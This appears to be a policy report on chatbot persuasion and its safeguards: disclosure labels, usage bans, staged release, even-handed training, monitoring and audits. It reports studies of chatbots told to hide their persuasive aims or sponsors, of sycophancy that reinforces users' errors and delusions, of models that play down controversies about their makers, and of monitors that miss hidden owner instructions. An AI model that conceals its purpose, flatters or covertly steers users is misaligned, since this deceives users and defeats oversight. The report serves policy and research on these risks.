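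Developers also monitor their own models. This works reasonably well against outsiders who misuse a model, because the developer usually wants to stop them. It fails when the owner gives the hidden instruction, since the people who would detect it work for the owner. Developers also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI's June report concerned posts against data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business. The report may be accurate, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would have investigated covert posts in favour of data centres as thoroughly. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable ones and are not typical, so they cannot show whether misuse is rising or falling.

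### Researcher access and incident reports

Independent researchers currently work with whatever conversations they can get. Bode and Groome report that Jonathan Nagler of New York University used conversations with Grok and a collection of donated ChatGPT conversations. Between 5% and 18% of queries were political, depending on the collection. Part of that spread may reflect who uses Grok and who donates conversations. A representative sample from the developers would help researchers find out.

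A developer could let researchers run their own classifier on its servers and take away only the totals, not anyone's conversations. They could then compare how often the chatbot gave one-sided answers across languages and versions. A dated list of changes to models and system prompts would let them check whether a shift in audit results coincided with an update. The European data-access rules that will soon cover ChatGPT may offer one route to such information.

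Access would also let outsiders test the monitors. A developer knows how many of its alarms were false, because staff review them, but it can't count the breaches its classifier never flagged. Researchers could plant 100 rule-breaking conversations among ordinary ones without telling the monitoring team. If the classifier caught 90, its true detection rate would probably be between about 83% and 95%. The test would cost very little and would replace the assumed 90% in the worked example with a measurement.

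Incident reports would help most with drift. OpenAI chose to publish an explanation of its sycophantic update, but another developer could have withdrawn a similar update without one. American reporting laws mostly cover catastrophes, so they would not have required a report. A useful reporting rule would require developers to record what changed, how many people received the change, how long it lasted, and who noticed it. Reports from several developers would also show whether the same training methods keep causing the same problem.

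A duty to report incidents would need a threshold, because chatbots give bad answers every minute and a regulator could not read a report on each. The duty could cover any change that a developer reverses because of how the chatbot influenced users, and any undisclosed instruction to favour a side. Reports on covert operations might have to wait until investigators have finished, because an operator who learns what exposed one account will avoid repeating it with the next.

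## Does disclosure protect people?

A notice on the screen can reach people while they can still discount what they read, but an incident report reaches the public only after a chatbot has influenced people. A developer or business customer could disclose four things, which are useful to different people.

| Disclosure | Whom it mainly informs | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | Someone who might take it for a person | Stop treating it as a person, or leave |
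| It is trying to persuade | Anyone talking to it | Look for the other side of the argument |
| Who pays for it or instructs it | Users, journalists, political opponents | Judge the motive and hold the sponsor responsible |
| How the model scored in persuasion tests | Regulators, researchers, business customers | Compare models and ask for safeguards |

A test score would be of little use to a resident asking a chatbot about the tram, because she cannot tell from an average effect on thousands of other people whether the chatbot is misleading her now.

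### Telling people it is an AI

European law now requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a notice the week before the requirement took effect. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent AI label. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the label of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

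Of the people who were shown the label, 98% remembered it afterwards, but they learned nothing new from it. Among those who saw no label, at least 98% knew they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

People learn more from a label when they don't know who wrote a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author. Of those who saw no author, 39% guessed that it was a human and 31% that it was an AI. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label.

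Two experiments on conspiracy theories gave conflicting results on whether it matters if people think a chatbot is human. In Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". In the second group, 45% clearly thought the expert was human. Belief fell by about the same amount in both groups.

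In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied 554 people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when participants knew they were debating an AI, and by about 13 when they believed they were debating a person. Participants also thought the supposed person was more neutral. The researchers had excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, so those left in that group may have been more credulous. Still, the result suggests that an AI label can make a chatbot less persuasive than if it passed for human, at least on health, though here the label weakened a correction of a false belief.

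### Telling people it wants to persuade them

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw both the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of using facts and evidence, and an order to conceal its aim. This group's views shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups.

This fits an established theory that people resist persuasion more when they recognise it. Someone who knows that a speaker is an advocate can ask what the speaker has left out. People who saw the instructions reported more counterarguing and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were hardly any angrier. The researchers recorded these reactions after measuring opinions, so the results cannot show that counterarguing caused the smaller shift in opinion.

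All three groups knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the chatbot, so that knowledge alone gave people little protection. The order to conceal the aim may have put people off more than the aim itself. If so, disclosing a chatbot's instructions would have less effect when they contain no such order. The experiment did not test this separately, because everyone in the third group saw all the instructions together.

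A general warning may reduce a chatbot's influence even if it doesn't say which side the chatbot will take. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one on housing policy and one on 15 other political questions. Before talking to a chatbot, some people read a short text explaining that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side. The warnings cut the change in opinion by 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

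The 48% figure is uncertain. The warnings reduced the shift by about 2.1 points, compared with an average shift of 8.4 points among people who saw no warning, which would be a reduction of a quarter. The two calculations probably differ because they weight the two studies differently.

Not every general caution works. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, some people read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that they should treat them as helpful tools, not final authorities. In an earlier version of the paper, the estimated effect of this caution was 0.017 SD, indistinguishable from zero. Orchinik and Rand's text warned that someone may have told the chatbot to persuade, while this one presented bias as unintended. That may explain the difference in results, but the two studies also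 covered different subjects, and nobody has compared the two wordings in one experiment.

The researchers showed all these notices just before or during a single conversation and measured opinions straight afterwards. People who saw the same warning every day might stop reading it. In a real campaign, the largest effect of disclosure might be that people leave when they learn the chatbot's purpose. The experiments couldn't measure how many would, because participants had to stay for a minimum number of exchanges.

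### Warnings about flattery

Warnings that help people resist a chatbot's arguments may not help when the chatbot agrees with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI. Others saw a warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong, and a third group also read that this harms relationships and well-being.

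The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. They did not reliably change how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise and make amends. The researchers conclude that warnings may give a "false sense of protection".

The paper's title overstates the contrast between trust and influence. People's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 to 0.09 SD, nearly as much as some measures of trust did, and the margin of error allows for a fall of up to 0.2 SD. The study provides stronger evidence that such warnings do little than that they change trust but not influence.

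A chatbot's influence might still change independently of how much people trust it. A trust rating is a considered judgement about the chatbot, whereas an argument can convince someone who doubts its source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warnings did not reduce this feeling. A chatbot that agrees with people also gives them nothing to argue against. Orchinik and Rand found the reverse pattern, in which opinions moved less but general trust in AI did not fall significantly. A developer therefore can't tell whether a notice reduced a chatbot's influence by checking whether it made users more wary.

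The evidence on delusions comes from simulations. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the simulated users reasoned perfectly from what they heard. Those who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how sycophantic it was, spiralled into false beliefs much less often than those who did not know. They could quickly spot an extremely sycophantic chatbot, but a moderately sycophantic one could still mislead them. A real person in distress would probably do worse than these simulated users.

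### Telling people who is paying

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored.

| How people chose a book | Share choosing a sponsored title |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored titles near the top | 22.4% |
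| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% |

The 5.7 percentage point difference between the labelled and unlabelled chatbots could be due to chance. Even a reduction of about 12 points, the most the margin of error allows, would leave the labelled chatbot far more effective than the search page. When the chatbot hid its aim, it sold fewer sponsored titles, but only 15% of people reported any steering.

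A warning worked on political opinions but not on books, possibly because people in the political studies already had a view to defend, whereas a reader looking for a novel may not mind that the recommendation is an advertisement. Even after the researchers explained everything, most people who had chosen to keep their book instead of taking a dollar still kept it.

The label also didn't name a sponsor. Learning that the company building the tram had paid for the advice might affect a resident more than the word "Sponsored". The closest test is by DiGiuseppe and Robison, who told some people that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their party. Others were told this too, but also read about political donations by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with an opposing politician. The shorter version reduced persuasion by 23% and the longer one by 28%, so the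 details about Altman added little, if anything.

### What happens to accurate information?

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment also shows that a warning can make people less likely to give up a false belief. Their chatbot was meant to correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and its instructions forbade it to invent evidence. Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34% of those who saw no warning abandoned it, compared with 22% of those who saw the longer warning about bias. People who saw that warning also wrote and argued more, and they became less willing to have AI challenge their opinions again.

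In the large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate. If a user heard 100 such claims and believed half of the true ones and half of the false ones, a warning that halved belief in both would prevent about 5 false beliefs and lose about 20 true ones. This rough calculation treats all claims as equally important, and it ignores that a chatbot can mislead people by stating some true facts and leaving out others. But it is still a strong reason not to put the same warning on every chatbot.

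A better rule would require the warning only when a chatbot has instructions to favour a side. If operators were honest, people could then take the absence of a warning as a sign that the chatbot had no such instructions. Public-health services would also be at a disadvantage, because a chatbot instructed to urge people to get vaccinated would need the warning too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the instructions judged the campaign more harshly and supported stronger penalties against it. Orchinik and Rand have not yet tested whether their warning also weakens persuasion that benefits people.

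### Publishing system prompts and test results

Few users would read a system prompt several pages long, but journalists and researchers would. They could search it for instructions to favour a side, compare dated versions, and run the published prompt on the developer's interface to see whether the answers match those in the public app. A lasting mismatch would be worth investigating, though memory, web search or safety filters could cause one even if the published prompt were accurate.

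The main weakness is that outsiders cannot tell whether the published prompt is the one in use. A company could also give some users a different prompt, as Velez and colleagues did in their eight-week experiment. An independent inspector with access to the company's servers could check for both problems. Publication also has drawbacks, because a prompt may reveal how to get round a safeguard, and business customers may regard their prompts as trade secrets.

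Even a complete and honest prompt doesn't show what the developer trained into the model. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more convincing. A developer could train a model to favour one party and then publish a prompt with an instruction to be balanced. It could also, without changing the prompt, use a second program to choose the most persuasive of several replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing such systems is hard without access to their objectives and logs. Publishing prompts can therefore expose a careless or hurried instruction, but it offers little protection against a developer that plans ahead.

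Test results depend on the topics, the instructions and the version of the model, all of which the developer chooses. Outsiders could repeat a test if the developer published those choices along with the results for each group, including the control group. A bank choosing a model to answer customers' questions about pensions could then avoid one that scored high on manipulation. But a propagandist could use the same results to find the most persuasive model. No experiment has tested whether publishing scores changes which models customers choose.

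### Freedom and burden

The usual argument for disclosure over restriction is that it respects people's freedom. Campaigns can still make their case, voters can still listen, and no official has to decide which arguments are too convincing. On this view, the 6.3-point shift that remained after people had read the chatbot's instructions doesn't mean disclosure failed, because they knew what the chatbot was doing and some of its arguments still convinced them, as a good speech might.

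Critics reply that disclosure leaves users to protect themselves. A developer can correct a fault once for everyone, but with a warning, each person has to stay alert in every conversation and check claims they may have no means of checking. Jacob Teeny, who studies the psychology of persuasion at Northwestern University, points out in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that someone might ask about dinner and be steered towards a politician. Few people would be on their guard then. Children and people with delusions would most need the warning, but they would probably be the least able to act on it.

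The argument from freedom is convincing for open advocacy, where people can use the information and the speaker has a legitimate interest in being heard. Disclosure also places some of the burden on the campaign, which loses persuasive power and goodwill. But the argument does little to justify letting a chatbot flatter users or invent facts as long as it carries a warning. Users lose no freedom if a chatbot stops telling them they are right when they are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing the model's behaviour, for example by having it ask questions before it takes a side.

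Disclosure also depends on the honesty of the people with the most to hide. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that notices of intent should be binding and open to audit, because an operator can misstate its purpose. A false notice could be worse than none, since a resident who reads that the chatbot has no position on the tram has a reason to be less wary.

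## Which limits on access and design would reduce the risk?

A warning helps only people who read it and act on it, but limiting who can use a chatbot or how it answers can also protect people who don't. These limits work better against careless users and honest companies than against determined propagandists, and several would block things that people value.

### Bans on political campaigning

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version in force since 20 November, forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Nobody may use the company's models to write bulk texts, decide which voter gets which message, or run a campaign chatbot that talks to the public. These bans apply even if a person checks each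 message first. A campaign may still ask for help with research, internal memos or a speech that a person will deliver.

Anthropic has been loosening its rules on political campaigning. In 2024, it banned the use of Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue. It reconsidered that broad ban the following year in its *Usage policy update*. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) puts the rules against fake accounts, fabricated news sites and hidden sponsors into one section, which covers both political and commercial deception. Since 12 November, campaigns have no longer faced a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, according to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). Google prohibits spreading misinformation, undermining democracy and passing off generated content as human work, according to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), which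 compares companies' terms.

Suppose a residents' group wants a chatbot that answers questions about the tram and openly urges people to vote yes. OpenAI would forbid it. Anthropic would probably allow it if the group was honest about who was behind it, and Google's rules don't obviously forbid it. A ban like OpenAI's hurts groups like this one most because, unlike a large party, they can't pay staff to write to voters.

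The ban is also easy to get round. Someone can ask for a speech, which OpenAI allows, and paste parts of it into texts that other software sends. OpenAI has sometimes enforced the ban. In 2023, Futurism covered the first known case of OpenAI policing how another company advertised its technology for political use. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the company that had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, after the Washington Post wrote about it.

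OpenAI says its limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI, but it sets no date or test for lifting them. The same policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI could read that phrase broadly enough to cover researchers who audit chatbots by posing as voters.

### Identity checks and age limits

OpenAI used to review its business customers' applications before they could go live. In October 2022, it stopped making customers wait for approval. On 9 November, three weeks before releasing ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead. It now requires approval for services that resell direct access to its models, but not for ordinary applications built on them.

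A developer could check only those business customers whose chatbots contact the public, confirming who owns the business and what the chatbot will promote. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) already require something similar of advertisers, who must give accurate information about their identity, ownership and affiliations, and a website or public profile that the company can review.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to open another account. But a propagandist can still set up a front company or steal a legitimate customer's access key. The checks also create a record of who is saying what, which could endanger a dissident group if its government obtained the record. Applying them only to customers who contact more than, say, 10,000 people a month would spare most small groups.

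Age limits mainly help against emotional dependence and bad advice. OpenAI forbids using its products to promote unhealthy dieting to minors or to shame them about their bodies, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) has additional guidelines for products that serve minors. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, went further and closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025.

Teenagers can get around an age limit by entering a false birthday or borrowing a parent's account. Checking documents is more reliable, but every adult would have to show identification before asking about depression or politics. Participants in the main persuasion experiments were adults, so the results do not show whether teenagers are easier to persuade. Until this is tested, a restricted version for teenagers seems better than shutting them out, because they also use chatbots for homework and news.

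### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI tried a staged release long before ChatGPT. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, but published only a small version. The company feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

During the staged release, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next largest scored 6.72. OpenAI said the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model, but it had not announced beforehand what score would have stopped the release.

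OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November, but nobody can tell whether the delay prevented misuse or the danger was never great. Two computer science graduates had published their own copy of the full model in August. A developer gains less from a slow release when others can build a similar model.

Staged release works better for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers than for one people can download. People who downloaded GPT-2 could keep it, but a company can withdraw a hosted chatbot or go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update. However, staging makes most people wait for a product that may be better than the one they have. Early volunteers also tend to be enthusiasts, so a chatbot could do well with them and still mislead people who know less about AI.

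### Training for even-handed answers

Anthropic trains Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and rigour. During post-training it rewards replies that do this, and it includes the same instruction in the system prompt for every conversation in the Claude app.

Anthropic scores the result by giving the model pairs of requests that take opposite sides, such as one for an essay in favour of the tram and one for an essay against it. A second model compares the two replies to check whether they are equally helpful and thorough. Anthropic published a set of 1,350 pairs on 150 topics in November 2025. It also counts refusals and checks how often the replies acknowledge opposing arguments.

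If a model treated 5% of the 1,350 pairs unequally, it would fail on about 68 of them. Its score would be the same whether those failures were split evenly between left and right or all favoured one side, so developers should also publish which side the failures favoured.

The test also measures balance rather than accuracy, so a chatbot that wrote equally polished essays for and against a proven fact would pass. A model could pass and still show a strong preference when someone makes it choose, as GPT-6.1 Sol did with its picks for the midterms. Even-handed training is still one of the more useful limits, because it protects ordinary users who ask for advice and has almost no downside for them. It does little when a business customer tells the model to take a side.

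### Who decides what is neutral?

A developer that wants to train a model to be even-handed first has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides. Whether a property tax should pay for a tram clearly does, but whether vaccines cause autism does not. Many questions are harder to classify, and a developer that misclassifies one can cause its chatbot to give millions of people misleading answers while believing it has removed a bias.

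Developers also have their own interests. xAI changed Grok's answers after Elon Musk complained about them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some companies' models play down controversies about their makers, though it found no evidence of this for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The paper suggests that developers add a rule requiring their models to be impartial about the company. Such a rule would be especially useful in debates about AI regulation, where every developer has a stake.

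Handing the decision to a government would be worse, because an error or a political preference would affect every chatbot, as it can under China's content rules. A better approach is to have people from opposing parties choose the test questions and to publish every reply. Anthropic has begun working with three outside groups, including the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations.

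The free-expression objection applies to bans as well as to neutrality. A campaign has a right to make its case, and voters have a right to hear it. A private company can normally choose its customers, but when a few companies supply most of the world's chatbots, their usage rules can restrict speech as widely as a law does, and the companies don't answer to a legislature or a court for them. The objection is strong against a ban on honest campaigning but weaker against rules on deception. Anonymous pamphlets have a long and often honourable history, and a dissident may need to withhold a name, but dissidents seldom need to invent evidence.

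### What limits on persuasion would cost

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. *AI Trials Observatory* (Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, November 2026) puts the average reduction in conspiracy beliefs at 0.45 SD across nine trials. One trial took place within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, when some Democrats thought it had been faked and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that a five-turn conversation with a chatbot reduced these beliefs by 0.38 SD compared with control conditions that included a fact sheet.

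In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand investigated why conversations with a chatbot can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In two experiments, 2,193 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory, and by 1.4 points after one about something else. Nearly a quarter of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false ended up thinking it more likely false.

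In the first experiment, the researchers varied the chatbot's instructions. Their results also suggest what some design limits would do.

| Chatbot's instructions | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Argue against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform the person, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Keep replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

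Only the version without facts differed reliably from the standard one. The experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six points, so the brief chatbot was not necessarily the best.

These results are a problem for any rule that allows chatbots to inform people but forbids them to persuade. A chatbot that only informed people changed their beliefs about as much as one that was trying to persuade them, so the rule would keep the benefit but also leave most of the chatbot's influence in place. Even asking questions can change minds. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, people became less convinced of conspiracy theories after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on their uncertainties. *Artificial Influence* argues more generally that nearly anything can persuade somebody, so a complete ban would have to cover a large share of AI or leave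 many loopholes.

Refusing to discuss politics would also have a drawback, though perhaps a smaller one. In trials with 2,858 people, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*) found that participants learned as much about political issues from talking to a chatbot as from searching the web. Someone whose chatbot refused to answer could therefore search instead and lose little, but some people would not bother to search.

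### Narrower design limits

A more practical design is to let a chatbot argue but train it to refuse to invent evidence, pose as a person, hide a sponsor or press someone to decide at once. This would block much of the manipulation described earlier while still letting a student practise for a debate or a smoker ask for encouragement to quit. Users will find ways round some refusals, as NPR's reporters did by saying they were in a hurry. The chatbot will also refuse some legitimate requests from novelists and teachers, so developers need to test for both kinds of error.

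Caps on message length are less promising. The AI Security Institute's chatbot lost its advantage over expert debaters only when the researchers slowed it down and held its messages to about 54 words. The brief chatbot in the conspiracy experiment averaged nearly 200 words, half the usual length, and was no less persuasive. A mild cap would probably achieve little. A cap of about 50 words would weaken persuasion, but it would also make a chatbot nearly useless for explaining a mortgage, and users could get round it by asking the chatbot to continue.

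Limits on memory would do little to reduce deliberate persuasion, since personalisation made almost no difference in the large British experiment. They might reduce mirroring, because ChatGPT's answers about the midterms leaned slightly towards the user's party when its memory was on. A developer could make the chatbot ignore stored information only when answering political questions, which would remove that lean without making people explain a long illness again in every conversation. A chatbot without memory also can't carry a user's delusion over from one day's conversation to the next, unless the user pastes in the old conversation.

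Separating advertisements from answers has stronger support, because labels did not reliably protect readers from a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles in the e-book experiment. OpenAI forbids advertisements that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice. It also bans advertising near sensitive subjects, including grief and unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. Some advertisements will still appear near these subjects, because a passing mention does not always rule one out and automated systems make most of the decisions.

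The advertising rules have drawbacks too. OpenAI bans all advertisements from government bodies, including public service announcements, so a health department cannot run one to tell people about a vaccine. Advertising also helps pay for free access, so a complete ban might leave poorer users with a worse chatbot.

### Open-weight models and the channels that reach people

A developer cannot enforce any of these limits on someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. Even small models can be persuasive, and larger ones are cheap to run. In 2023, *Artificial Influence* put the price of renting computers to run an open model the size of GPT-3 at under $20 an hour. Keeping a model closed only partly solves this, because someone could steal its weights and spread them online.

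Open-weight models weaken limits on access more than limits on design, since a campaign that one developer turns away can switch to another model the same day. The group behind Dean.Bot had already asked its builder to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology. Most people use chatbots without modifying them, so design limits such as even-handed training still protect them when a propagandist is using a different model.

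Other controls apply to the channels that carry messages, so they work regardless of the model. American phone carriers require organisations to register before sending bulk texts from ordinary numbers, and they can block senders who break the rules. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the law on automated calls, so callers generally need consent to use them. Social networks can remove groups of fake accounts or limit how many strangers a new account can contact. Campaign law can require a message to name whoever paid for it.

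These controls would not stop people from visiting a chatbot on a campaign's own website, and a foreign government can ignore another country's campaign law. Registration takes time and money, and small campaigns have less of both. The owner of a channel may also block someone for its own reasons. In January 2026, Meta barred general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's service for businesses, and European competition authorities investigated whether Meta was excluding rivals to its own assistant.

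### From 100,000 users to 50 million

Suppose a developer has a new chatbot with 100,000 users and wants to offer it to 50 million. The developer could expand in stages and relax some limits as the evidence improves. The figures in the table assume that each person has eight conversations a week, about as many as in the eight-week experiment, and that users ask for voting advice in 0.01% of conversations, as Anthropic found in September.

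| Users | Requests for voting advice per week | Limits on access | Checks before expanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 80 | Adult volunteers only; no advertising or business customers | Persuasion trial; tests for even-handedness, flattery and refusals |
| 1 million | 800 | Adults chosen at random from a waiting list; a few business customers, none contacting the public | Comparison with people still on the waiting list; accuracy of voting information |
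| 10 million | 8,000 | Open to all adults, up to the limit; advertisements kept out of sensitive conversations | Outside audits in several languages; comparison of answers with and without advertising |
| 50 million | 40,000 | Restricted version for teenagers; business customers may contact the public after identity checks | Every later update starts with a small random group |

The design limits, which would apply from the first day, include even-handed training, a refusal to deceive people, and a rule against letting advertisers influence answers. The developer would not cap messages or ban persuasion in general, because users would lose more from either limit than they would gain in protection.

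Four weeks at the first stage would produce about 320 requests for voting advice. If 10% of the replies contained an error, the developer could estimate that rate to within about three percentage points, precise enough to reveal a serious fault. Misuse would be much harder to learn about. At the rate Anthropic reported, 100,000 users would break the election rules about 16 times a week, too few to reveal much about how propagandists might use the chatbot. Some risks become visible only as the number of users grows, so the developer has to keep monitoring after each expansion.

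The developer should decide in advance what results would stop it from expanding access. For example, it might stay at 1 million users if the chatbot gave the wrong registration deadline in more than 1% of relevant answers, or took a side without being asked in more than 2% of political conversations. These figures are illustrative, but setting limits early makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The developer should also avoid expanding in the six weeks before a major election, because conversations about voting rose about tenfold in that period in 2026.

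Four weeks at each of the first three stages would delay the full release by 12 weeks. The developer might lose customers to a less careful rival, and most of the 50 million users would wait three months for any improvements over existing chatbots. Few laws would require this delay. The EU's strictest platform rules apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a chatbot with 50 million users worldwide would probably have fewer than that there.

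If a rival published an equally persuasive open-weight model during those 12 weeks, keeping business customers out would achieve much less, and the developer could reasonably admit them sooner. It should still finish the tests for flattery and one-sided answers, because the rival's release would not protect the people using this chatbot.
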